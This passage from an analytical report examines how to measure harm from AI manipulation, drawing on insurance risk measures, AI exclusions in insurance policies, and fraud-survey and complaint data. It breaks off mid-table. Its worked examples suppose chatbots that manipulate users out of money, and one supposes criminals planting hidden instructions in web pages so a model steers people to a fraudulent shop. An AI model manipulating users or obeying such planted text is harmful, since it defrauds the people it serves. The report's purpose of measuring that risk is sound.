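Record-keeping matters too, because insurers usually keep one file of policyholders and another of claims, and regulators ask for the number of claims as well as the amounts. Frees suggests that regulators ask for the number partly because "amount" can be defined in different ways, such as the money already paid or the money the insurer expects to owe, so counts are less prone to error. For manipulation, counts may well be more prone to error than amounts, because judges often disagree about which replies count as manipulation, whereas a bank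 statement usually shows how much someone sent.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

An insurer that held only enough money to cover its expected loss would run short in many years. It therefore needs a figure for bad years, and the financial industry has two standard ones. For a total loss S and a small probability p, such as 1%:

VaRₚ(S) = the smallest amount x for which P(S > x) ≤ p

ESₚ(S) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ VaRᵤ(S) du

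Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that S exceeds with a probability of no more than p. When p is 1%, VaR is the 99th percentile of S. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Averaging the total losses in the worst ten of a thousand simulated years gives an estimate of ES.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) observe in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk measures the least one could lose in the worst 1% of cases, which is a rather strange thing to measure. It doesn't reflect how much worse the losses could get. Two products could both have a value at risk of $1 million even if one never lost more than $1.1 million and the other occasionally lost $500 million.

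Value at risk has another defect, which concerns adding risks together. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. One of them is subadditivity. For any two risks X and Y, a measure ρ should satisfy

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

so that holding two risks together is never worse than the sum of holding each alone. Value at risk can break this rule.

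If two independent chatbots each have a 0.8% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss and otherwise cause none, each has a 1% value at risk of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them causes a loss is about 1.6%, so the pair has a value at risk of $10 million, even though the individual values sum to zero. Expected shortfall avoids this problem. It is $8 million for each chatbot, because the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.8% with a $10 million loss and another 0.2% with none. For the pair, it is about $10.1 million, well below the sum of $16 million.

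If an AI regulation required each product to have a value at risk of zero, a company could launch both chatbots, or split one large product into several small ones, and comply even though the combined risk would break the rule in a single product.

Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call value at risk a risk measure, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. That seems too harsh, because value at risk satisfies subadditivity for some common distributions, including the normal one, and estimating it requires less information about the worst cases, which are hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed. Some theorists have also questioned subadditivity itself, along with the companion rule that doubling every loss exactly doubles the risk. A person who loses all their savings may be more than twice as badly off as one who loses half. Still, the Basel Committee, which sets international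 standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk, and most of its reasons would apply equally to losses from manipulation.

### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve avoids the choice of a single percentile by giving the probability of exceeding every possible loss. Insurers use two versions, which Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, say people often confuse:

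Aggregate: A(x) = P(X₁ + … + X_N > x)

Occurrence: O(x) = P(the largest of X₁, …, X_N > x)

The aggregate curve shows the chance that a year's total loss exceeds a given amount, and the occurrence curve shows the chance that the year's largest single loss does. Homer and Li illustrate the difference with four simulated years. Two years each have one event costing 100, one year has no events, and one year has two events costing 500 and 300. Based on these four years, the chance that the total exceeds 600 is 25%, but the chance that any single event does is zero.

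Insurers often describe a point on the exceedance curve by its return period, which is one divided by the probability. A loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year has a return period of 100 years. Value at risk is one point on this curve. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, asks them for the single-event loss with a return period of 100 years for wind and 250 years for earthquakes.

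*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) shows that the area under the aggregate curve equals the expected loss, E[N]E[X]. One graph therefore contains both the expected loss and the tail. In the article's table of invented hurricane losses, Category 1 hurricanes are the most common, with a 4% chance each year, and a Category 5 hurricane costs the most, at 15 million. But Category 2 contributes most to the expected loss, because a 3% chance of losing 3 million averages 90,000 a year, against 45,000 for Category 5 and 40,000 for Category 1.

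Exceedance curves are less informative about frequency. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, one can calculate the frequency from the probability of no events, but Homer and Li warn that this is difficult when events are common, because that probability is then almost zero. For example, a chatbot that harms 20,000 people by $50 each and one that harms 10,000 people by $100 each would have nearly identical aggregate curves. To show how many people were affected, a developer would need to report that number separately.

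### Three models, three rankings

Suppose three language models each have a million conversations. On average, model A manipulates 20,000 people into losing $50 each, model B manipulates 1,000 people into losing $2,000 each, and model C manipulates 10 people into losing $150,000each. For each model, the number of victims follows a Poisson distribution and the loss per victim is fixed.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
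|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss per victim | $50 | $2,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected loss | $1.0m | $2.0m | $1.5m |
| Standard deviation | $7,000 | $63,000 | $474,000 |
| Value at risk (1%) | $1.02m | $2.15m | $2.7m |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | $1.02m | $2.17m | $2.9m |

A is the worst model by frequency, B by expected loss and C by either measure of the tail.

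C's figures come from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The chance of more than 17 victims is about 1.4%, and the chance of more than 18 is about 0.7%, so the 99th percentile is 18 victims, or $2.7 million. The expected shortfall is the average of the worst 1% of cases, which includes all those with 19 or more victims and enough of those with exactly 18 to make up the 1%. That average is about 19.3 victims, or $2.9 million.

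C ranks first only above about the 87th percentile, where its total overtakes B's. At the median, C's total is $1.5 million, compared with $2.0 million for B, and there is a 13% chance that C does less damage than A's average of $1.0 million. A full exceedance curve would show where C and B cross. It would also show, for example, that C has an almost 3% chance of exceeding $2.5 million, while B has practically none.

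The number of conversations matters even more. With 100 million conversations instead of one million, the expected losses are a hundred times larger, but the standard deviations are only ten times larger, because random variations in individual losses partly cancel out. C's value at risk is then about $161 million and B's is about $201 million, so B is now the worst model by value at risk as well as by expected loss. If every victim's loss were independent, a high percentile of the total loss for a chatbot as widely used as the leading ones would be barely above the average.

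This would not help the people harmed by C, about a thousand of whom would still lose $150,000 each. A developer who cares about ruined individuals should therefore look at individual losses as well as the total, just as insurers keep an occurrence curve alongside the aggregate one.

### When one flaw reaches everyone

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI. A human con artist can deceive only a limited number of people in a week, and different con artists make different mistakes. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the others.

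Suppose instead that A's victims are all harmed by a single flaw. There is a 5% chance that criminals find a way to plant hidden instructions in web pages that make the model recommend a fraudulent shop. If they do, 400,000 people lose $50 each before the company fixes the flaw, and otherwise nobody loses anything. The average is still 20,000 victims (5% of 400,000), and the expected loss is still $1.0 million. But the 1% value at risk rises from $1.02 million to $20 million, more than seven times C's, so A now has the worst tail even though its individual losses are the smallest.

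The variance formula still works in this case because it doesn't require N to be Poisson. The shared flaw raises the standard deviation of the number of victims from about 140 to about 87,000, and multiplying by $50 gives a standard deviation of $4.4 million for the total. The Poisson assumption hid this risk because it treats each victim as independent of the others.

Value at risk also describes A's new situation poorly. It is zero at the 5% level, because the chance of any loss is exactly 5%, but $20 million at the 1% level. Expected shortfall is $20 million at both levels.

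One could also count the attack as a single event costing $20 million. The total is the same, but the occurrence curve is completely different because the largest loss is now $20 million rather than the $50 lost by each victim. This choice often matters in insurance contracts, because many deductibles and limits apply per event.

### How insurers treat losses from AI

Insurers have worried about this kind of shared failure. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests to concern about "systemic, correlated losses" after a series of expensive public incidents.

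The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million, so the number of claims can't be the whole problem. More likely, the insurer doesn't know the total in advance. A policy limit caps what it can owe one client, but if a thousand clients use the same model, it may have to pay a thousand limits at once.

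*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares this with hurricanes and pandemics, which also produce many claims at once. Insurers can pass those risks on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, partly because an outside event such as a named storm triggers the claims, and partly because the damage increases with something measurable, such as wind speed. According to the paper, a faulty update to a widely used model has neither feature. The lack of a severity scale seems harder to solve. A contract could use the date a flaw was disclosed as the trigger, but there is no measure comparable to wind speed for the severity of manipulation.

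AI exclusions became much more common in 2026. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced its first that year, according to the law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). A general liability policy with one of these exclusions doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. WR Berkley's exclusion is broader. It applies to several kinds of professional and management liability cover and removes any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

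The two exclusions would affect different harms from manipulation. If a chatbot encouraged a user to injure themselves, the claim would probably fall under bodily injury. If it talked a user out of a pension, the chatbot's provider would be more likely to claim on its professional liability policy. Jones Day notes that other policies may still pay for some AI losses. For instance, a company accused of exaggerating what its AI can do might be able to claim on its cyber policy or its directors' insurance.

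Some insurers have limited AI coverage instead of excluding it completely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure hits many clients at once, according to the Marketing AI Institute. For the invented models, such a policy might cover a business sued by one of C's victims, but not a business caught up in the attack on A. Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI errors can repeat across many transactions and that losses may become more correlated.

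Concern about correlated AI losses so far exceeds the evidence for them. The Decoder's examples are separate disputes, including a lawsuit for at least $110 million over false statements in a Google AI summary and a case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how to price insurance for AI agents, judges the risk of many simultaneous claims to be low at present, or manageable through exclusions, but expects that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. Exclusions protect only the insurer and leave the loss with the policyholder or the victim.

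John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to arrange cover, so he has an interest in keeping it available, but the concern is reasonable because so many ordinary products now contain some AI.

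AI companies face the same limit on cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated losses, which would leave ordinary losses to private insurers. The proposal is modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents.

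### Frequency and severity in payment fraud

Insurers publish figures on one kind of loss that often involves manipulation, the theft of money from businesses by deception. The cyber insurer Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 of its customers. Business email compromise and funds transfer fraud together made up 58% of claims in 2025. In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email account. In funds transfer fraud, they get a payment sent to the wrong account, often by using a compromised email account to impersonate a supplier.

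Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* gives a frequency of 0.47% for business email compromise, up 15% on the year before, and an average loss of $27,000, down 28%. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $127 per policy. The changes imply a frequency of about 0.41% and an average loss of $37,500 in the previous year, or about $153 per policy. Expected loss therefore fell by about 17% even though frequency rose.

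Coalition credits better security and a faster response to incidents. It sells security services as well as insurance, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation. The same pattern could appear if criminals started targeting more small companies, perhaps with the help of AI, and the averages are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The figures for the latest year may also change as late claims arrive.

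Transfer fraud is more expensive. About half of these claims began with a compromised email account, and those cost an average of £83,000. Coalition also recovered $21.8 million of stolen money during the year, at an average of $202,000 per incident, or about 108 incidents. Since the average recovery was so much larger than the average loss, the recoveries probably came mostly from large thefts. If so, the most extreme losses would look considerably worse when measured by money stolen than by money finally lost. In 64% of closed claims, the policyholder had no out-of-pocket loss.

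These categories only partly match manipulation. Coalition found that in 20% of funds transfer frauds, criminals sent false instructions directly to a bank without contacting the company's employees. An insurer doesn't need to separate these cases from those where a criminal deceived an accountant, because it pays for the missing money either way.

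## How do fraud researchers count victims and measure their losses?

Researchers use population surveys and complaint databases to estimate how much fraud a whole country suffers, because an insurer's files cover only its own customers and the losses they claim for. In a survey, researchers ask a random sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, then scale up the answers. A complaint database contains only the frauds that victims choose to report. Most frauds work by deceiving someone, so these methods are the closest thing to an established practice for measuring harm from manipulation.

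### The American fraud survey

At the end of 2017, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions about fraud to its national crime survey. Interviewers asked about 51,200 adults whether someone had tricked them out of money in the previous 12 months. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports the results for seven kinds of fraud, including fake charities, invented debts and false romances.

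The survey counts only people who lost money, so it leaves out failed attempts. It also leaves out fraud against businesses and identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's details without their knowledge. Without identity theft, the count is fairly close to a count of successful manipulation, because every victim handed something over after being deceived.

Morgan estimates that 3.0 million adults, or 1.25%, were victims. Allowing for sampling error, the number was probably between 2.7 and 3.3 million. Victims lost $3.2 billion in total. The mean loss was $1,090 and the median was $200.

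The estimate depends much more on the definition of a victim than on sampling error. Counting everyone who said yes to an opening question gives 3.9 million victims. The Bureau's usual figure of 3.0 million leaves out people who got their money back. Its strictest definition gives 1.9 million, because for some types of fraud it also requires that the victim tried to recover the money and had no chance of succeeding. The Bureau developed these extra tests because a seller who never delivers may be dishonest or merely incompetent, and the buyer often can't tell which. People who judge chatbot transcripts have a similar problem separating manipulation from honest error.

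The survey measures common frauds well but rare ones poorly. Fraud involving products and services accounted for 65% of victims and 58% of the money. Romance scams and other "relationship and trust" frauds accounted for 5% of victims but 18% of the money, with a mean loss of $3,610. Investment fraud affected about one adult in 7,000, so the sample included at most ten victims. The published totals imply national losses of only about $56 million from investment fraud, but one more victim with a large loss in the sample could have changed that figure a great deal.

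Morgan expects the true total to be higher than $3.2 billion, because the Bureau caps the largest recorded losses to protect people's privacy. Interviewers also didn't ask the fraud questions when a relative answered on someone's behalf, so the survey probably missed many people with dementia. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page lists 2017 as the latest year with data, five years before ChatGPT's release, so the survey can't show whether chatbots have affected fraud.

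### The survey in England and Wales

The ONS's Crime Survey for England and Wales has included questions on fraud since 2015. ONS counts a fraud whether or not the victim lost money, then groups cases by whether the victim lost nothing, was fully refunded, or was not fully refunded. This is more useful than the American design for studying manipulation, because one survey covers both frauds that cost people money and many that did not.

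The ONS estimated about 4.1 million frauds in the year to December 2024, a third more than a year earlier. That is roughly 8 per 100 adults, compared with 1.25 victims per 100 in the American survey. The gap is weak evidence that people in Britain are more gullible or criminals there more active, because the figures cover different years, and the British one counts incidents rather than victims and includes frauds without a loss. More than half of the British incidents are bank and credit account fraud, in which criminals often use stolen card details without having to persuade the cardholder of anything.

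### People who are defrauded more than once

Both surveys need a rule for handling repeat victims. The American interviewers asked for details of only the most recent incident of each type of fraud. Between 1% and 6% of the victims of each type had experienced it more than once. For these victims, the Bureau added the average loss for that type to the loss from the most recent incident.

This adjustment works if repeat victims lose about as much each time as other victims do. It can understate losses if they don't, as the invented example of the financial-advice chatbot shows. The worst-hit user made payments of $1,000, $4,000, $14,000 and $30,000. If she described these to an interviewer as one fraud, the survey would record her full loss of $49,000. If she described them as four frauds, the survey would record the last loss, $30,000, and add $6,200, the average of the five victims' most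 recent losses. Her recorded loss would be $36,200, and the total for all five victims would be $37,200 instead of $50,000.

ONS handles repeat victims differently, by limiting how many similar incidents one person can add to the national estimate. Until 2019 the limit was five. Since then ONS has set it separately for each type of crime, at the 98th percentile of the number of incidents that victims report. Without a limit, one respondent who reported a hundred incidents could make the national figure jump from year to year. But a limit also leaves out some of the incidents reported by the people victimised most often. The sociologist Sylvia Walby and her colleagues argued that the old limit of five hid much of the violence against women, who are often attacked repeatedly by the same man.

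An AI developer has less need to cap the number of incidents it counts per victim, because it can count them in its own conversation logs rather than scale up from a sample or rely on anyone's memory. It can also report how many users were affected once, twice or ten times, which neither a capped total nor a count of victims would show.

### Complaints to the FTC and the FBI

The largest American complaint database is the Consumer Sentinel Network, run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency. According to the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The database also includes reports from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some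 losses twice.

The FBI's centre covers internet crime against businesses as well as individuals. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 453,000 concerned online fraud, which accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses.

Unlike the American survey, the FTC's database includes attempts that failed. Quartz (2026) reports that about a million people complained of imposter scams in 2025, in which a criminal poses as a bank, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts. Roughly four in five had lost nothing. The FTC can learn from these reports what criminals are trying, but not how often they try, since most people who receive a suspicious call hang up without reporting it.

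The table compares the American figures. Each mean other than the survey's comes from dividing the total loss by the count beside it.

| Source | What it counts | Total loss | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fraud survey, 2017 | 3.0 million victims | $3.2bn | $1,090 | $200 |
| FTC, all fraud, 2025 | 3 million reports | $15.9bn | $5,300 | – |
| FTC, imposter scams, 2025 | about 200,000 reports with a loss | $3.5bn | $17,500 | $700 |
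| FTC, people aged 60 and over, 2025 | about 123,000 reports with a loss | $3.0bn | $24,400 | $900 |
| FBI, all complaints, 2025 | 1,008,597 complaints | $20.9bn | $20,700 | – |

The means are not all comparable. The FBI figure and the FTC figure for all fraud include complaints from people who lost nothing, which lowers both figures. For example, HousingWire gives the "average loss per senior victim" in the FBI's data as $38,500, but that is $7.75 billion divided by all 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over. If half of those people had lost nothing, the average for the rest would be $77,000.

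Older people who reported a loss to the FTC had a median loss 4.5 times that in the survey, but a mean loss more than 20 times as high. Fraud grew between 2017 and 2025, and people are more likely to complain about a large loss, so complaint data are a poor guide to the typical victim's loss.

### Fewer reports, larger losses

Complaint counts can fall while reported losses rise, so counts alone can hide growth in online crime. The FBI received 880,418 complaints in 2023 and 859,532 in 2024, a fall of 2%. Over the same period, reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, and the average loss per complaint rose from about $14,200 to $19,300.

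Consumers reported 25% more in losses to the FTC in 2024 than in 2023, while the number of fraud reports stayed about the same. The FTC attributes the increase to a rise in the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money, from 27% to 38%. If the number of reports was exactly the same, the number of people with a loss rose by about 41% and their average loss fell by about 11%. The FBI also reported a much larger total, but in its data the average loss per complaint rose.

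The ranking of fraud types also depends on the measure. People report imposter scams to the FTC most often, but investment scams cost more than twice as much, at $7.9 billion in 2025, about half of all reported losses. In the FBI's data, phishing and similar tricks drew the most complaints, 191,561, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams drew only 72,984 but cost about $8.6 billion, an average of roughly $118,000 per complaint.

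Contact methods also rank differently by total loss and by median loss. Among older people in 2025, scams that began on social media cost the most in total, $750 million, with a median loss of $599. Scams that began with a phone call cost less in total but had a median loss of $3,000.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count complaints involving AI separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 such complaints and more than $893 million in losses. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

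The average AI-related complaint therefore involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But the overall average includes many complaints, such as those about phishing emails, where the person may have lost nothing. Online fraud is a fairer comparison, and its average was about $39,000 per complaint. So the FBI's data give little reason to think AI made individual frauds more expensive in 2025, but they don't rule it out, because the AI-related complaints may involve a different mix of scams. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

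The count is probably unreliable. It includes only complaints that refer to AI, and victims of romance scams usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI acknowledges that the true figures could be higher. The count may also include scams in which AI didn't help deceive the victim, since people defrauded by a fake investment platform that advertises "AI trading" might mention AI in their complaints. The $893 million is best read as the losses in cases where someone noticed or suspected AI, not as an estimate of how much harm AI caused.

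### Counting people who lost more than a set amount

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) also gives the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing more than $10,000 and the number who reported losing more than $100,000.

| Reported loss | People in 2020 | People in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
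| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

In 2024, 24,804 older people reported losing more than $10,000. They were 23% of those who reported any loss, up from 12% in 2020. Prices rose by about a fifth over those four years, which would push some losses past $10,000, but that can't explain an increase this large.

The 5,125 people who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 5% of loss reports and 68% of the money lost. The FTC doesn't give the share for everyone who lost more than $10,000, but it was at least 76%, and probably a good deal more. This is because the 19,679 people who lost between $10,000 and $100,000 lost at least $197 million together, or 8% of the $2.4 billion total.

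Large losses continued to grow in 2025. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 6,769 older people, 6% of those with a loss, each lost more than $100,000 that year and together accounted for 70% of the money lost. Their losses averaged about $310,000, compared with about $8,000 for everyone else. The median loss stayed at about $900, although total losses rose by a quarter. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of older people who reported a loss at about 123,000, 12% more than in 2024. The mean loss rose by about 11%, so more victims and larger losses contributed about equally to the higher total.

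Which age group is worse off also depends on whether harm is measured by frequency or by extreme loss. After adjusting for population, older people were 14% less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2025, but more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000. One reason may be that older people have more savings to lose. An awareness campaign designed to reduce the number of victims would therefore focus on younger adults, while one designed to prevent ruinous losses would focus on older people.

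Counting the people who lose more than a fixed amount measures frequency in part of the tail. The count corresponds to one point on an exceedance curve, though it gives a number of people instead of a probability. Because fraud losses are so uneven, one victim's enormous loss can sharply raise the total but changes the count little. But with a threshold of $100,000, someone who loses $101,000 counts the same as someone who loses $5 million, and someone who loses $99,000 does not count at all. Publishing counts at two or three thresholds, as the FTC does, reduces this problem.

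These figures depend on who reports and what they include. The FTC warns that its data are not a survey and that people choose what information to give. Only 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave an age. In 2024, relatives or carers filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. This suggests that the American survey may have missed some of the largest losses because it didn't reach people who couldn't answer for themselves.

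### The same loss to different people

A $25,000 loss may annoy one person and end another's retirement. The published FTC and FBI totals add up dollars regardless of how much the victims had to begin with. Morgan breaks victims down by household income, but breaks losses down only by the type of fraud and whether the victim went to the police.

Economists often assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. If someone with wealth W loses L, the harm on this assumption is

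h = ln(W) − ln(W − L)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone with $50,000 who loses half of it suffers a harm of 0.69. Someone with $1 million who loses $100,000 suffers a harm of 0.11. The first person lost a quarter as much money but suffered more than six times as much harm.

The formula gives an infinite harm for people who lose everything. Researchers can avoid this by including future income and pensions in W, but they would then need far more information about each victim than a complaint form provides. A simpler option is to record whether the loss exceeded a set share of the person's savings, such as half. Like the FTC's measure, this would count losses above a threshold, but the threshold would depend on the victim's savings.

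### Distress, health and lost trust

Morgan also reports a non-financial measure of harm, which covers moderate to severe distress, serious problems at work or school, and serious problems with family or friends, including an inability to trust. Of all fraud victims, 53% had at least one of these. The figure was about two-thirds for victims of invented debts, false job offers, fake prizes and relationship fraud, 47% for product and service fraud, and 29% for charity fraud.

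Median losses fit the distress figures better than mean losses do. Prize and grant fraud caused distress more often than fraud involving products and services, even though its mean loss of $430 was about half as large. Its median loss was higher, at $200 compared with $100. A few large losses raise the mean for products and services. The median may fit better because the distress measure records only whether a person had problems, not how serious they were.

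In a 2015 survey of fraud victims by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, an American charity, half reported severe stress from the fraud and more than a third reported depression. Both surveys relied on victims' own accounts of the fraud's effects, and neither could show how the same people would have fared without it. People who are already depressed may also be easier to deceive, so it is hard to tell whether the depression or the fraud came first.

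These figures are a kind of frequency, because they give the share of victims above some level of suffering. Researchers need a common scale for distress and money to calculate an expected loss that includes both.

### Weighting offences by sentence

A crime harm index uses prison time as that scale. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud developed the best-known, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, in 2016. It weights each type of offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as the starting point for a first offender. Murder has a weight of 5,475 days, or 15 years. The index multiplies each weight by the number of offences and adds up the results, so a town with one murder and few thefts can have a higher total than a town with hundreds of thefts.

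The index is easy to calculate, and its weights come from a public process instead of one researcher's opinion. The main objection is that sentences reflect how much the offender is to blame as well as the harm done, so an accident and a deliberate attack can have very different weights even if they leave the victim with the same injuries.

Fraud raises another difficulty, because its harm varies so widely. If every fraud has the same weight, the index is only a count of frauds multiplied by a constant. One could instead use the English guideline on fraud from 2014, which takes the amount of money into account. For the most blameworthy offenders, including those who deliberately target vulnerable people, it sets these starting points:

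| Loss | Starting point | Days in prison |
|---|---|---|
| £2,500 | 36 weeks | 252 |
| £50,000 | 3 years | 1,095 |
| £1 million | 7 years | 2,555 |

The sentence rises much more slowly than the loss. A fraud of £1 million involves 400 times as much money as one of £2,500 but carries only about ten times the sentence. If an index applied these weights to each victim's loss, twenty losses of £2,500 would score 5,040 days, while a single loss of the same total, £50,000, would score 1,095. Such an index would therefore give more weight to frequency than to severity. The formula based on wealth does the opposite when all the victims are equally well off.

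### What would make up for a scam?

Wellbeing valuation asks how much extra money would restore a victim's satisfaction with life. Researchers first use survey data to estimate how much lower life satisfaction is among victims than among similar people who were not defrauded. They then estimate how strongly life satisfaction depends on income. If it rises by b for each unit of the logarithm of income, and a scam lowers it by d, the compensation C for someone with income Y is

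C = Y(e^(d/b) − 1)

In 2021, the UK consumer organisation Which? estimated the average harm to a fraud victim's wellbeing at £2,509 a year, about four times the average financial loss of £600. The total across all victims was £9.3 billion a year. If the estimate is even roughly right, a measure that counts only financial losses leaves out most of the harm.

The main objection is that victims may differ from other people in ways the researchers didn't measure. Lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life and may be more willing to talk to a stranger who turns out to be a fraudster. Part of the £2,509 would then reflect loneliness rather than the effect of the scam.

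The result is also sensitive to the estimated effect of income, b. A smaller effect produces a larger compensation. Suppose someone earns £30,000, b is 1 and d, the scam's damage to life satisfaction, is 0.08. The compensation is about £2,500. If b is only 0.5, the compensation rises to about £5,200, even though the damage to life satisfaction is the same.

As an average, the £2,509 also doesn't show how badly the worst-affected victims fared.

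### A changed vote

Some of these methods would still work for manipulation that costs nobody any money. If a chatbot were manipulating people into switching their votes, researchers could separate attempts from successes, as ONS separates frauds with and without a loss, and report how many people the chatbot had targeted repeatedly. But asking voters whether a chatbot manipulated them would not work well, because they may never notice, whereas fraud victims usually discover that money is missing. Researchers would need a control group, like the people who read flip cards in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

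Measuring severity is much harder. The voter loses no money, and wellbeing valuation would put the harm at zero if the voter was perfectly content. A crime harm index would also put it at zero unless the manipulation was illegal. The harm to an individual voter is mainly process harm, which none of these scales measures.

The harm to everyone else depends on the result of the election. If a candidate leads by 10,000 votes, 4,000 voters switching to the runner-up would not change the winner, but 6,000 would. The average harm per changed vote is zero in the first case and possibly very large in the second. Multiplying the average number of changed votes by an average harm per vote would be misleading, because the harm per vote depends on how many votes change. People will also disagree about whether the new winner is worse.

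Counting the people affected beyond a set threshold avoids assigning a monetary value to a vote. Researchers could report how many people changed their vote, and how many moved more than 10 or 50 points on a 100-point opinion scale, compared with a control group. Using both point thresholds would distinguish a chatbot that nudges many undecided voters from one that turns a few people into extremists.

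## What does a heavy tail do to averages and totals?

About 6% of the older Americans who reported a fraud loss in 2025 accounted for 70% of the money lost. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up so much of the total. Averages can describe fraud losses badly, and probably losses from AI manipulation too, because one victim can lose more than hundreds of others combined. They work well for height, which varies too little for one person to change the average much.

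### Pareto and lognormal losses

Researchers often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, a type of power law. The probability density of a loss of size x is

p(x) = Cx^(−α)

for every x above some minimum, x_min. The constant C makes the probabilities add up to one, and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The physicist Mark Newman works out the consequences in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*:

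Share of losses above x: P = (x/x_min)^(−(α−1))

Mean: x_min (α−1)/(α−2)

Median: x_min 2^(1/(α−1))

The losses above x make up a share W = (x/x_min)^(−(α−2)) of the money. Combining this with the expression for P eliminates x, and gives the share of the total that falls on the top fraction P of victims:

W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

The formula holds if α is greater than 2. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), apply it to US household wealth, for which α is about 2.32. The power is then 0.32/1.32, or about 0.242, and 0.01 raised to that power is about 0.33, so the richest 1% hold about 33% of the wealth. The richest 0.01% hold about 11%, so wealth is as concentrated within the top 1% as in the whole population.

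Many other texts, especially in insurance, use α for the exponent in the formula for P, which is one less than the exponent in the density. Authors often call this smaller number the tail index, so US wealth has a density exponent of 2.32 and a tail index of 1.32. Confusing the two can produce believable but wrong answers. For example, someone who mistook a tail index of 2.32 for a density exponent would conclude that the top 1% held 33% of the total, when they actually held 7%.

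The main alternative to the Pareto distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. Losses can take this form when several factors multiply together, such as a victim's savings, the share a fraudster asks for and the number of payments. Beyond some size, losses are much rarer under a lognormal distribution than under any Pareto distribution. The lognormal's mean is always finite and equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss.

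### Mean and median

A few huge losses raise the mean but hardly affect the median, so a high ratio of mean to median is a quick sign that losses are concentrated among a few victims. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner with a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857, a ratio of 4.3. The table shows the share of losses that the worst-hit 1% of victims would bear under each distribution, for this ratio and several others.

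| Source | Median | Mean | Ratio | Top 1%, Pareto | Top 1%, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
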